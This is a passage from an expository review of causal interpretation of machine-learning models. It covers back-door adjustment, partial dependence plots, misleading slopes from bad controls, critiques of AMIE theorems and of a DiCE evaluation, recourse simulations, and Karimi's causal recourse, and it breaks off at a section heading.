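2. C blocks every back-door path between T and Y.

A path is usually blocked when C contains a variable in the middle of it. If education raises both income and repayment, the path income ← education → repayment creates an association between income and repayment, and comparing only people with the same education removes it. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point to. A collider blocks the path unless C includes it or one of its effects.

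Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, draw a graph in which one variable is both a confounder and a collider. In the loan example, suppose that education raises income and repayment as before, that wealthy parents raise both education and income, and that conscientiousness raises both education and repayment. The model needs to include education because it confounds income and repayment, but education is also a collider between parental wealth and conscientiousness. Graduates whose parents had no money were probably more conscientious than other graduates, since they got their degrees without that help. So once the model compares people with the same education, parental wealth becomes associated with conscientiousness, and through them income becomes associated with repayment. Adding either parental wealth or conscientiousness to the model blocks this path.

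The criterion has to hold separately for each feature that an explanation changes. Suppose education affects income, income affects savings, and all three affect repayment. If nothing relevant is unmeasured, the model gives the right effect for savings, because education and income come before savings, but the wrong total effect for income, because savings come after it. A list of counterfactuals from one model can mix valid and invalid estimates that are worded the same way.

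### Reading effects off a black box

Zhao and Hastie, both statisticians, noticed that a popular tool for inspecting predictive models already uses the formula that goes with the back-door criterion. To draw a partial dependence plot for income, an analyst sets everybody's income to £20,000, leaves their other features alone and averages the predictions, then repeats this for £25,000 and so on. The height of the curve at t is

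E over C of f(t, C),

where the average runs over everyone's other features. Pearl's adjustment formula for the effect of an intervention is

E[Y | do(T = t)] = E over C of E[Y | T = t, C].

If f is the conditional expectation, the two right-hand sides are the same. Zhao and Hastie say that the plot shows a causal effect if C meets the back-door criterion, and that otherwise it has no clear causal meaning.

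A related tool draws one curve for each row instead of averaging. Zhao and Hastie warn that even if the model matches the real mechanism perfectly, such a curve shows the expected outcome of changing a feature only if that feature affects none of the others. Their warning also applies to a counterfactual explanation that changes only income, because that explanation is the first point where the applicant's curve crosses the bank's threshold.

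Zhao and Hastie tried the tools on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that air pollution does not affect any other feature in the data and that the other features block all the back-door paths. With each of three algorithms, predicted prices hardly changed as nitric oxides rose to about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, then fell above that level. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal, since pollution might be a proxy for something unmeasured.

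In the raw data, houses farther from the city's employment centres cost more. In the model's curves, the predicted price fell as distance increased with everything else held fixed, mostly within the first two units of distance. Both can be right, because houses farther out may have less crime around them, and less crime raises prices. The total effect of distance can therefore be positive while its direct effect, with crime and the other variables held fixed, is negative. In that case, someone who reads "closer to the centre, this house would have cost more" as a statement about the total effect gets the sign wrong.

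In data on 398 car models, acceleration correlated strongly with fuel economy, but the plots showed only a small effect, and its direction depended on the algorithm. For 39,797 news articles, the title's emotional tone appeared to change the number of shares by up to 30% in the raw data but by no more than 10% in the plot. Zhao and Hastie rely on their own judgement for the causal assumptions in all these examples. They recommend the plots as a source of hypotheses, not as a replacement for a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study.

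### Three good predictors with misleading slopes

Linear models show exactly how much a change in a perfect predictor's output can differ from the real effect. In the three cases below, every noise term has variance 1, every causal arrow has strength 1, and the predictor is trained on unlimited data.

In case (a), a hidden trait Z, such as caution with money, affects both X, how promptly someone pays phone bills, and Y, how well they repay a loan, but X does not affect Y.

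X = Z + noise, Y = Z + noise

The best slope for predicting Y from X is their covariance divided by the variance of X. The covariance equals the variance of Z, which is 1, and X has variance 2, so the slope is 1/2. Someone who pays her phone bills one unit more promptly is on average half a unit more cautious, and the slope reflects only this association. If she sets up automatic payments to raise X by 2, the prediction rises by 1 but her repayment doesn't change.

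In case (b), income X affects savings M, and savings affect repayment Y.

M = X + noise, Y = M + noise

Once the model has savings (M), income (X) adds no information about repayment (Y), so E[Y | X, M] = M and the slope on income is 0. But raising income by 1 raises both savings and repayment by 1, so its total effect is 1. To recover this effect, an analyst has to pass the change along the graph by using the output of a model for savings as an input to the model for repayment, as *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) explains.

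In case (c), income X affects repayment Y, which affects S, a credit score recorded after the loan and left in the data.

Y = X + noise, S = Y + noise

The difference S − X is the sum of the two noise terms. They have the same variance, so the best guess for Y's noise is half of that sum. Therefore E[Y | X, S] = X + (S − X)/2, or X/2 + S/2. The model's coefficient on income is half of income's true effect, and its coefficient on the symptom is also 1/2, even though the symptom has no effect on Y.

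| Case | Feature changed | Slope in the model | Real total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) hidden common cause | X | 1/2 | 0 |
| (b) mediator among the inputs | X | 0 | 1 |
| (b) mediator among the inputs | M | 1 | 1 |
| (c) symptom among the inputs | X | 1/2 | 1 |
| (c) symptom among the inputs | S | 1/2 | 0 |

In cases (b) and (c), nothing causes X except its own noise, as if an experimenter had assigned income at random. There are no back-door paths, but the slope on X is still wrong because the model includes the mediator in (b) and the symptom in (c). *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) calls such variables "bad controls". Accuracy tests will not detect them, because they improve prediction. Adding the mediator cuts the variance of the prediction error from 2 to 1, and adding the symptom cuts it from 1 to 1/2, so a developer who cares about prediction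 should keep both.

The data also cannot always show which case applies. In case (a), X and Y each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The variances and covariance would be the same if X caused Y with an effect of 1/2 and Y had extra noise of variance 1.5. If the noise is Gaussian, these two worlds produce identical data, but the model's slope is the true effect only in the second. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) notes that other noise distributions can reveal the causal structure of a linear system, but this guarantee does not cover hidden confounders.

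Flaxman and colleagues also simulated five small causal models, trained a predictor on each and compared the features' SHAP scores with their real effects. A cause that acted through a measured mediator had a low score despite its large effect. A consequence of the outcome and a common consequence of the outcome and another feature both had high scores but no effect. A confounded feature correctly got a low score, because the common cause was among the inputs. The same would happen in case (a) if Z were measured, because E[Y | X, Z] = Z and the slope on X falls to 0.

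*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that predictive models commonly give drugs for high blood pressure a coefficient with the opposite sign to their causal effect. This is probably because doctors prescribe these drugs to people who are already at risk. A patient who receives a counterfactual explanation of such a model could read that she would have been in the low-risk group if she had not been taking her medicine. Fixing the coefficient at its causal value removes this problem but makes the predictions less accurate.

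### Does a change in the prediction at least reveal a cause?

Estimating the size of an effect with a predictive model is difficult. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the easier question of whether a feature that changes the prediction is a cause of the real outcome. For a yes-or-no feature, the paper defines the "model intervention effect" as the change in the predicted probability when the feature goes from 0 to 1 and the other features stay fixed. The average over all rows is the average model intervention effect (AMIE).

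They make two assumptions throughout. The data must be faithful to the causal graph, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it and never because two influences happen to cancel. And the model must reproduce the conditional probabilities in the data exactly. They then state four theorems, all for models that contain no consequence of the outcome:

- Theorem 1: if there are no unobserved variables, a feature has a non-zero AMIE if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome.
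- Theorem 2: suppose some direct causes are unobserved, but each has a cause or an effect among the features. Cheng and colleagues call such a cause an activator and such an effect a proxy. Observed direct causes, activators and proxies then all have a non-zero AMIE.
- Theorem 3: under the conditions of Theorem 2, a feature that is none of these can have a non-zero AMIE only if it causes a proxy, shares an unobserved cause with a proxy, or has a special kind of path to the outcome that runs through colliders (an "inducing path" or a relaxed version of one).
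- Theorem 4: a feature that merely causes a proxy, or shares an unobserved cause with one, is independent of the outcome, so an independence test can remove it.

A linear model shows how the false alarms in Theorem 3 arise. Suppose a hidden U causes Y, a proxy P equals U + V + noise, where V is another feature, and all variances are 1 as before. Then E[Y | P, V] = (P − V)/2. The slope on V is −1/2, although V neither affects Y nor correlates with it, because the model uses V to subtract V's contribution to P, which is unrelated to U. Testing V and Y for independence reveals the false alarm, provided nothing else links them.

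In the theorems, "causal" has a narrower meaning than most readers would expect. In case (b), income gets an AMIE of zero, which is correct because income is not a direct cause, but a person who wants to improve her chances of repaying would be wrong to ignore it. Under Theorem 2, case (a) is a success because prompt phone payments are a proxy for hidden caution. Cheng and colleagues open with ice cream sales, which predict drownings without causing them. If the weather is unobserved and affects both, ice cream sales are also a proxy, and under Theorem 2 they are an acceptable substitute for the weather. That may be reasonable for checking whether a model has picked up a real mechanism, but it doesn't help someone who wants to prevent drownings.

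Theorem 1 also fails in one direction. Let W be a fair coin, and let X = 1 with probability 0.8 if W = 1 and 0.2 if W = 0. Suppose Y = 1 with probability 0.5 when X = 0, and setting X to 1 changes this probability to 0.7 if W = 1 and to 0.3 if W = 0. Then X is a direct cause of Y, but its AMIE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × (−0.2) = 0.

The example meets the theorem's conditions because both variables are observed, neither is a consequence of Y, and the data are faithful. In particular, X and Y are not independent, because Y = 1 in 62% of cases with X = 1 and 50% of cases with X = 0. If X did not depend on W, both figures would be 50%, and the example would violate faithfulness. In their appendix, Cheng and colleagues correctly prove that a direct cause must change the probability of Y for some values of the other features. They then conclude that the AMIE is not zero, without considering that the changes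 may cancel in the average.

If X is not a direct cause, each individual change is zero and so is the average. A non-zero AMIE is therefore evidence of a direct cause under the theorem's conditions. An AMIE of zero does not rule one out, because individual changes can cancel in the average. This cancellation does not affect a counterfactual explanation, which concerns only one row. If the explanation changes a single feature and the predicted probability changes, that feature is a direct cause, as long as the model is exact, no relevant variable is hidden and no input is a consequence of the outcome.

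Cheng and colleagues tested the theorems on random causal graphs with 40, 60 or 80 variables. They generated 10,000 rows from each graph and fitted logistic regressions and random forests. Without hidden variables, average "consistency" between the direct causes and the features with non-zero AMIE was between 92% and 100%. With two to six hidden variables that had activators or proxies, it was between 84% and 99%.

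These scores are less informative than they seem. The paper defines consistency as the size of S₁ ∪ S₂ divided by the size of S₁, where S₁ is the set of true direct causes and S₂ is the set of features with a non-zero AMIE. This ratio cannot be below 100%, because a union is at least as large as either of its parts, yet nearly all the reported values are below 100%. Cheng and colleagues probably meant the intersection, which gives the share of true causes that the AMIE found, as the column label "Rec Rate" in one of their tables suggests. But that measure counts only missed causes, so a method that flagged every feature would score 100%. The simulations therefore test whether direct causes get a non-zero AMIE, but not whether other features get zero, which matters more to someone who is about to act on an explanation. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower scores with hidden variables to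 false discoveries, but false discoveries cannot lower a score that counts only missed causes.

In a third simulation, Cheng and colleagues hid direct causes that had no link to any feature. The recovery rate fell to between 69% and 86%, and they conclude that a causal reading is impossible with such "standalone" causes. This is too strict, because a noise term represents unobserved causes with no link to the features, and the derivation above allows noise. The models in this simulation were also much less accurate, at 63% to 81%, and a noisier outcome makes weak effects harder to tell from zero.

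The assumption that the model is exact is a bigger problem in practice. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on simulated car insurance data in which the direct causes of a claim's cost are the damage to the car, its value and theft. Both models were 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six highest AMIEs all belonged to values of direct causes. In the random forest, only five of the top ten did, and the severity of the accident, which is not a direct cause, came fourth. Cheng and colleagues suggest that experts who know the true causes could use the AMIE to pick the better model, but without that knowledge they can't choose between the two by accuracy.

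The conditions are easiest to defend when the features alone produced the outcome. Cheng and colleagues mention labelling, where somebody assigns a class to each case by looking at its features. A model trained to predict a loan officer's past decisions from the same forms the officer saw would be close to this. Its counterfactuals could show what influenced the officer, but not what makes people repay.

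### What the search adds

In the cases so far, an analyst chose one feature and changed it. A counterfactual generator selects both the features and their new values, which creates three further problems.

Most generators can change several features at once. The adjustment formula still works if T stands for a set of features, as Zhao and Hastie show, but the conditions are harder to meet. No feature outside the set can be a consequence of any feature in it, and there must be no hidden confounding for any feature in the set. If an explanation raises income and prompt phone payments together and the prediction goes up by 12 points, some of those points may come from the phone payments and reflect no real effect, and nobody can tell how many from the total. The formula also estimates the effect of setting every feature in the set to its new value. In case (b), an explanation that raises income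 by 1 and savings by 3 raises the prediction by 3, but a person who raises her income by 1 and lets her savings follow will on average gain 1.

A generator can also produce a counterfactual unlike any case in the data. In the earlier example of three lending rules, no past borrower had an income of £45,000 and savings of £4,000, so overlap fails. Even without confounding, the records cannot show how often such people repay. Generators that stay close to real data reduce this problem, but they tend to change correlated features together, which makes it more likely that at least one changed feature is confounded.

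The third problem is selection. A generator keeps an input because the model's prediction for it is favourable, whereas the causal researchers Shmueli and colleagues describe choose the treatment before they estimate its effect. Every model makes errors, so the search tends to find inputs for which the prediction is too favourable.

Suppose the bank lends when the model estimates at least an 80% chance of repayment, and 100 possible changes to an application would each really give a 70% chance. The model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If an analyst picks one change in advance, its estimate has only about a 2% chance of reaching 80%. But the chance that at least one of the 100 estimates reaches 80% is 90%. The generator will then report such a change as a counterfactual, with an estimate at least 10 points too high. Neighbouring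 inputs usually share much of their error, so a real search has fewer independent chances of finding a large overestimate, but the bias is still upward. Scoring the chosen input with a second model, fitted to different people, would remove most of this bias, because the search did not select for the second model's errors.

A second model does not help if the association is misleading, and the search tends to select misleading associations too. In case (c), income and the later credit score have the same slope, 1/2, but the credit score varies more, with a standard deviation of 1.73 against 1 for income. The distance of Wachter and colleagues divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is proportional to the standard deviation if the noise is Gaussian. A change of one standard deviation therefore counts as the same distance for either feature, but it raises the prediction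 by 0.87 through the credit score and by only 0.5 through income. As a result, the nearest counterfactual changes only the credit score, which has no effect on repayment, and leaves income unchanged, although income does have an effect. The problem is worse when the credit score is a more accurate sign of repayment. If its noise has variance 0.25 instead of 1, its slope rises to 0.8 and the slope on income falls to 0.2.

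### Which models can explain the world?

In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, the philosopher Buijsman argues that machine learning can provide causal explanations, but mainly with models built for the purpose. He separates finding the causal graph from measuring the strength of its arrows.

Some methods infer the causal graph from the data, either by testing which variables are independent of each other or by scoring candidate graphs on how well they fit. With only two variables, independence tests cannot determine which one causes the other. Scoring always produces a complete graph, but that graph is often wrong. Buijsman cites a method that compares neural networks built on different graphs. In 100 runs, it found one true arrow 54 times, reversed that arrow 35 times, and included one false arrow 95 times.

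For the second task, Buijsman recommends double machine learning, an estimator built for treatment effects that fits one model for the outcome and another for the treatment. He argues that ordinary predictive models are systematically biased because they ignore how the other variables affect the treatment. Most models used in practice are biased, but a perfect conditional expectation would give the correct effect even without a model of the treatment, if the conditions of the derivation hold. Real machine learning models are imperfect, partly because most are trained to keep their weights small to avoid fitting noise. In case (a) with Z measured, the correct slope on X is 0, but training with a penalty of 0.5 times the sum of the squared slopes gives a slope of 0.18, because the model spreads some of Z's influence onto X. An estimator built for treatment effects can correct this kind of bias,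 but it still needs unconfoundedness and cannot correct for an unmeasured Z.

Buijsman sees a more modest role for predictive models, as a source of candidate explanations. Researchers have begun to extract small sets of structural equations from large neural networks. On a simple task about prices, equations with at most two intermediate variables matched the behaviour of Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in 85% of test cases. If the variables in such equations are physical quantities, the equations are also a candidate explanation of the world. Buijsman expects many candidates to be wrong, because the equations reproduce the model's faults. For example, if a climate model violates the conservation of energy, the equations extracted from it will too.

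Buijsman's main example is a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. Buijsman calls the level of care a confounder and suggests that adding it to the inputs might reduce the bias. But asthma led to the better care, so care is a mediator. The model's estimate of the total effect of asthma under the hospital's policy may well have been correct. Using that estimate to change the policy would be dangerous, because a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know how asthma affects patients who get the same care. Adding care to the inputs would show this only if some patients with asthma had received ordinary care. If the hospital always followed its policy, no patients with asthma received ordinary care, and overlap fails.

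Buijsman concludes that researchers can start with equations from a predictive model but must refine them by testing what happens when somebody intervenes. For the pneumonia model, they would need evidence from outside the hospital's records, such as data from a hospital that treated some patients with asthma on an ordinary ward.

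## A test against known causal models

A simulation can show both of a person's potential outcomes, which real records never do, because its author can rerun the equations for the same simulated person with the same noise. Smith (2023), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, used this to check explanations generated by DiCE. The equations contradicted the explanation in 10 of 30 cases, and Smith concluded that people need to know the causal structure before they trust such explanations. A recalculation of the 30 cases supports that conclusion for one of the three structures tested, but the conflicts in the other two have other causes.

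### Thirty counterfactuals

Smith invented data very loosely modelled on university students. The features are four grades (x₁, x₃, x₆ and x₇), age (x₂), gender (x₄) and whether the student has a bursary (x₅). The outcome is a score, y. Students with at least the average score are in class 1 and the rest are in class 0.

Age, gender, the bursary and the grades x₁ and x₆ always affect y directly. The roles of x₃ and x₇ vary:

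- **Chain:** x₇ affects x₃, which affects y, so x₃ is a mediator.
- **Fork:** x₃ affects both x₇ and y, so x₃ is a confounder of x₇ and y.
- **Collider:** x₇ and y both affect x₃, and neither x₃ nor x₇ affects y.

For each structure, Smith trained a logistic regression to predict the class from all seven features, picked five students, and had DiCE generate two counterfactuals for each student, all of which switched the predicted class. Smith then made the same changes in the equations by hand, using Pearl's three steps, and counted a conflict whenever the resulting y belonged to a different class from DiCE's prediction.

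Conflicts occurred in three of ten cases for the chain, two for the fork and five for the collider. Smith calls these results "definitely not conclusive" and recommends repeating the test with 500 to 1,000 counterfactuals. Even if the 30 cases were independent, 10 conflicts would be compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 51%. A difference as large as that between the fork and the collider would arise by chance about a third of the time.

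### One row in full

In the chain and the fork, the equation for the score is

y = 0.4 + 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₃ + 0.7x₄ + 0.4x₅ + 0.4x₆ + noise

The first student in the chain data has x₁ = 54.41, x₂ = 20.25, x₃ = 18.95, x₆ = 77.00 and x₇ = 51.36, with zeros for gender and bursary. Her score of 81.7 is above the average of 79.07, so she is in class 1. DiCE predicts class 0 if x₆ falls to 69.20 and x₇ rises to 53.36.

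1. Infer the noise. The known causes of y add up to 83.3, so her noise term for y is about −1.6. The equation for x₃ is 0.4x₇ plus noise, and 0.4 × 51.36 = 20.54, so her noise term for x₃ is −1.59.
2. Set the variables. Replace x₆ with 69.20 and x₇ with 53.36.
3. Recompute. Now x₃ is 0.4 × 53.36 − 1.59 = 19.75, and y is 0.4 + 32.65 + 8.10 + 11.85 + 27.68 − 1.59 = 79.09.

Smith gets 79.08. Both figures are above 79.07, by 0.01 or 0.02 points, so the student stays in class 1 and the row counts as a conflict.

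The verdict also depends on whether x₃ changes. Smith sets only the features that DiCE changed and lets the others follow from their causes, so x₃ rises with x₇. But DiCE's counterfactual lists x₃ at its old value of 18.95. If x₃ stays at that value, y is 78.6, the student drops to class 0 and the conflict disappears.

(The calculation above uses 0.4 as the effect of x₇ on x₃, although Smith prints 0.6. With 0.6, the noise term would be −11.9, whereas Smith reports −1.58.)

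### Where the conflicts come from

Recalculating all 30 rows from the published values gives 12 conflicts.

| Structure | Conflicts reported | Conflicts recalculated | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 3 (2 if x₃ is held fixed) | x₃ and y have the same noise |
| Fork | 2 | 2 | Errors in the classifier |
| Collider | 5 | 7 | Changes to features that do not affect y |

In the chain, x₃ and y should have separate noise terms. Smith writes them as u₃ and u_y but lists the same number for both in every row. The first rows of the dataset, printed to six decimal places, confirm this. For the first student, subtracting the effects of the known causes from y leaves −0.5337, as does subtracting 0.4x₇ from x₃. The program probably added one column of random numbers to both variables.

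This accident creates a hidden common cause. Anyone who knows x₃ and x₇ can calculate the noise as x₃ − 0.4x₇ and use it to predict y. Substituting it into the equation for y turns the term 0.6x₃ into 1.6x₃ − 0.4x₇. A classifier trained on these data therefore predicts y best by overstating the effect of x₃ and giving x₇ a negative weight, even though raising x₇ raises y. In the worked row, DiCE raised x₇ to move the student into the lower class, but in the equations that change adds about half a point to her score.

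The same weights explain the other two conflicts in the chain. DiCE lowered one student's x₃ from 23.2 to 19.0. Under the equations, this change takes 2.5 points off a score of 82.3 and leaves the student in class 1. Under the classifier's weight of 1.6, it takes off 6.7 points, enough to move the student to class 0. The other case is almost identical. If the noise terms had been separate, a well-trained classifier would have given x₃ a weight of 0.6 and x₇ no weight. It would have put all three of these counterfactuals in class 1, and DiCE would not have proposed them. So none of the three is evidence that a chain by itself misleads a generator.

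Neither conflict in the fork involves x₃ or x₇, the two features that make it a fork. In one, DiCE raised a student's grade x₁ and her age to move her from class 1 to class 0, although both changes raise y. Another counterfactual for the same student raised only her age and led to the same prediction. A logistic regression can give that prediction only if its weight on age is negative, whereas the true effect is +0.4 per year. Age explains little of the variation in y, so a modest error in training could have reversed the sign of that weight. In the other conflict, lowering x₁ by 8.3 reduced a score from 100.7 to 95.7, still above the cut-off of 93.6, so the classifier's prediction must have implied a larger drop.

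The fork's starting classes are also wrong. Smith lists a student with a score of 94.1 in class 0 and students with 92.6 and 92.9 in class 1, which no single cut-off could produce. As a result, five of the eight agreements concern students whose scores were already on DiCE's target side of the cut-off. These agreements count as successes even though the change did not move the outcome across the cut-off.

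The features reveal each student's noise term, so unpredictable noise does not explain the conflicts in either structure. In the fork, x₇ and y have the same noise.

The collider, x₃, gives the clearest result. The printed equations omit the effect of y on x₃ that makes it a collider, but the data include this effect, because x₃ = 0.4x₇ + 0.6y + noise fits all five students. x₃ is therefore an effect of the outcome, like the later credit score in case (c) of the previous section.

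Two collider rows do not reproduce. For the fourth student, DiCE changed only x₇, from 59.7 to 47.2 in one counterfactual and to 48.6 in the other. Since x₇ does not affect y, the score must stay at 64.1, below the cut-off of 66.84. Smith prints 73.1 for both and counts two agreements, but both are conflicts. (Five other scores in the chain and collider tables are off by 0.4 points or more, without changing a class.)

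With this correction, all seven counterfactuals in the collider rows that change x₃ or x₇ conflict with the equations, and all three that change only real causes of y agree with them. Smith's separate worked example also fits this pattern. DiCE changed only x₃, which left the score at 67.0, but the example appears as an agreement because the student was already above the cut-off.

### Larger simulations

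Three months before Smith's paper, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) ran a larger test of this kind in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. They used four known causal models, with ten runs of 200 people each, and recorded how often people's real outcomes became favourable after they followed the advice.

Two of the models have the same three-variable setup, except that all the features in the first are causes of the outcome, while the second includes a feature that is an effect of it. In the second model, counterfactual explanations improved almost nobody's outcome. The same happened in a model of Covid infection that included symptoms and a model of programming skill that included activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. For programmers, the explanations only suggested changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (recorded changes to code), and never a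 degree.

In the version with only causes, the researchers report that causal recourse, which uses a causal model to find actions that change the prediction, improved close to 50% of outcomes. This is expected of any method that stops just past a 50% cut-off, as the nearest counterfactual also tends to do. Even if the model is exact and every feature is an unconfounded cause, about half of the people who follow such an explanation will not get the outcome they want. A conflict rate of a third, or even a half, therefore does not by itself show a causal mistake.

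König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, ran a bigger test with five sets of invented equations and a causal model fitted to real data on college grades. Each model had one cause of the outcome and one effect of it. In each of ten runs, they applied the recommended changes to 5,000 rejected people (1,000 for college grades) and computed the true outcomes, keeping each person's noise unchanged.

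The simplest causal model shows how a change can alter a prediction without altering the outcome. The cause C takes whole values from −4 to 4, the outcome is Y = C + noise, and the effect is E = Y + C + noise, where each noise term is −1, 0 or 1. An outcome of 0 or more is favourable. Take someone with C = −1 and E = −3. Her Y must be −1 or −2, so her outcome is unfavourable. But among people with C = −1 and E = 0, Y is always 0, so an exact predictive model gives them a 100% chance of a favourable outcome. If she raises E to 0 without changing C, her predicted chance rises from 0% to 100%, but her outcome stays the same.

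The second column below shows how far the original probabilities overstated the true chance of a favourable outcome for people who had followed counterfactual explanations. The third column shows the difference between their acceptance rates under the original model and under a model retrained on data that included one-third from such people. All figures are averages in percentage points.

| Equations | Overstatement | Change in acceptance |
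|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise added | 70 | −94 |
| Linear, noise multiplied | 65 | −85 |
| Nonlinear, noise added | 97 | −88 |
| Nonlinear, noise multiplied | 16 | −1 |
| Linear plus noise, then cubed | 41 | −98 |
| College grades | not measured | −81 |

A method that recommends changing only causes, and only when the changes are likely to improve the real outcome, lost no acceptances in any of the six settings.

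These figures are close to a worst case by design. König, Fokkema and colleagues assigned a lower cost to changing the effect than to changing the cause, to bring out the differences between methods. The experiment therefore measures how misleading a counterfactual explanation is when it changes an effect of the outcome, but not how often a generator with ordinary settings would produce such an explanation. This could happen often, since the usual distance measure also favoured changing the symptom in case (c).

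Other recent simulations use known equations to answer different questions. Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2025), in *RealAC*, compared their own generator with DiCE and others on two invented datasets of 10,000 and 12,000 rows. DiCE changed the prediction in at least 99.6% of cases on both. They also calculated a causal edge score, which compares how probable the original and changed features are under the true causal relationships, with values near 0 being best. DiCE scored −11.3 and −21.7, against −6.6 and −5.9 for RealAC. (The first DiCE score may be a copying error, because all six of DiCE's results on that dataset are virtually identical to C-CHVAE's.)

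A good causal edge score means that the changed features fit together, for instance that x₄ has moved with x₃, but not that the real outcome has changed. In both datasets, a fixed rule calculates the true class from the features. In the first, a row belongs to class 1 if more than two of the sines of x₁ to x₅ exceed 0.5. Arefeen and colleagues could easily have applied the rule to each counterfactual to check whether the true class changed along with the prediction.

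*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) simulates loan applicants whose actions affect both their features and their real scores. However, it measures the lender's prediction error after people respond, not the success of individual explanations.

### What a decisive test would measure

The most informative measurement would compare how far a person's real outcome moves when she follows an explanation with how far the prediction moves. Counting changes of class hides the size of these movements. In Smith's worked row, for example, a hundredth of a point decided the result. The test also needs each person's outcome without any change. Otherwise it would credit the explanation for people who were already on the target side, like the students in the fork.

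To separate causal errors from training errors, researchers could run the generator on both an ordinary classifier fitted to the data and a model that gives the exact probabilities, calculated from the equations. If explanations of the exact model also overstate people's chances on average, that error comes from the limits of inferring causes from the features. Any additional overstatement with the fitted classifier comes from imperfect training and the search's bias towards overestimates.

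Researchers should start with equations that have separate noise terms and only causes as features, then add a hidden confounder, a mediator or an effect of the outcome, one at a time. They should report results both with the unchanged features held fixed and with those features allowed to change with their causes, since this choice alone settled one of the three conflicts in the chain.

The generators should run with their default settings and with several distance measures, so that nobody decides in advance whether altering a cause or altering an effect counts as the smaller change. Much of the software already exists. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) provides 14 generators in one library and a common procedure for comparing them on 18 datasets.

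*ProCause* (2025), a paper on how to test methods that recommend interventions in business processes, warns that synthetic data may unintentionally favour certain algorithms, especially when researchers use it to evaluate their own new method. It also warns that good results may not carry over to real settings. Generating a larger sample from the same invented equations cannot fix these problems. Fitting the equations to real records, as König, Fokkema and colleagues did for college grades, makes the simulation more realistic, but the researchers still have to assume the causal graph.

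## Generating counterfactuals with a causal model

Researchers who assume a causal graph can use it during the search for counterfactuals, as well as to check explanations afterwards. The generator can then calculate how changing one feature would change the others, and recommend an action instead of a list of feature values. The methods in this section aim only to change the prediction, so the action may not improve the real outcome.

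### The assumption of independent features

Someone who acts on an ordinary counterfactual explanation will end up with the feature values it lists only if the features she changes do not affect any others. Plečko and colleagues call this usual assumption "independently manipulable features". In the corresponding causal graph, every feature has an arrow to the prediction and none has an arrow to another feature.

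In their loan example, the applicant earns 1 and spends 0.5, the bank requires a gap of 1, and each extra unit of income raises her spending by α. An analyst who assumes independence is in effect setting α to 0, and tells her to raise her income by 0.5. The rise she really needs, 0.5 / (1 − α), grows quickly as α approaches 1:

| α | Gap if she earns 0.5 more | Rise in income she needs |
|---|---|---|
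| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 10 |
| 1 or more | 0.5 or less | No rise is enough |

Good advice requires an accurate value for α as well as an arrow from income to spending in the causal graph. If α is near 1, an error of 0.05 in its value can double the answer.

### From nearest inputs to cheapest actions

Ignoring the links between features can also make advice too demanding. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that lends if salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. Counterfactual explanations would tell her that a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 would have been enough. But people in this example save 30% of their salary:

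balance = 0.3 × salary + noise

Each extra dollar of salary therefore adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the total, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Her balance would grow to $28,000 without further effort. If she followed the advice to earn $100,000, she would get the loan, but her raise would be two and a half times as large as necessary.

Karimi and colleagues therefore change what the generator searches for. The usual problem is to find the cheapest change δ to the inputs:

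minimise cost(δ) subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

They search instead for the cheapest set of interventions A:

minimise cost(A) subject to f(x_A) ≠ f(x)

Here x_A is the list of features the applicant would have after carrying out A, calculated with Pearl's three steps. If every structural equation is a function gᵢ of the feature's causes plus noise, the three steps reduce to one line for each feature:

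- If A sets feature i, its new value is xᵢ + δᵢ.
- Otherwise, its new value is xᵢ + gᵢ(new values of its causes) − gᵢ(old values of its causes).

The noise term cancels because it is the same before and after the action. The method needs the complete equations and assumes no hidden confounders.

Karimi and colleagues prove that their solution never takes more effort than the action taken from a counterfactual explanation, provided that action is feasible. This follows because the new search includes that action among its candidates, so their experiments measure only how much effort is saved. In one case from the German credit data, the older method's solution for a 32-year-old man was to wait six years. The new method's solution was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan from 24 months to 22. Measured as a share of each feature's range, this took 42% less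 effort. For 50 rejected applicants, the older method's actions took on average 39% more effort when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

These savings depend on structural equations that Karimi and colleagues fitted by linear regression. They used the same equations to choose the actions and to predict their consequences, so the experiment does not test whether borrowing $800 less would shorten the loan.

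With a causal model, a generator can also distinguish two kinds of feature that the applicant cannot change directly. Her race stays the same whatever she does, while her credit score can change, but only as a result of something else, such as paying off a debt. Without arrows between features, a generator has to either hold the credit score fixed or recommend changing it directly, which she can't do.

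Some actions do not cut a feature off from its causes, as a standard intervention does. Someone who borrows money from her family to increase her balance will presumably go on saving part of her salary, so her salary will still affect her balance. Karimi and colleagues model this as an additive intervention, which adds an amount to the feature and leaves the influence of its causes in place. Similarly, an insulin injection adds to the patient's insulin level without switching off the body's own regulation.

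### Searching among the noise terms

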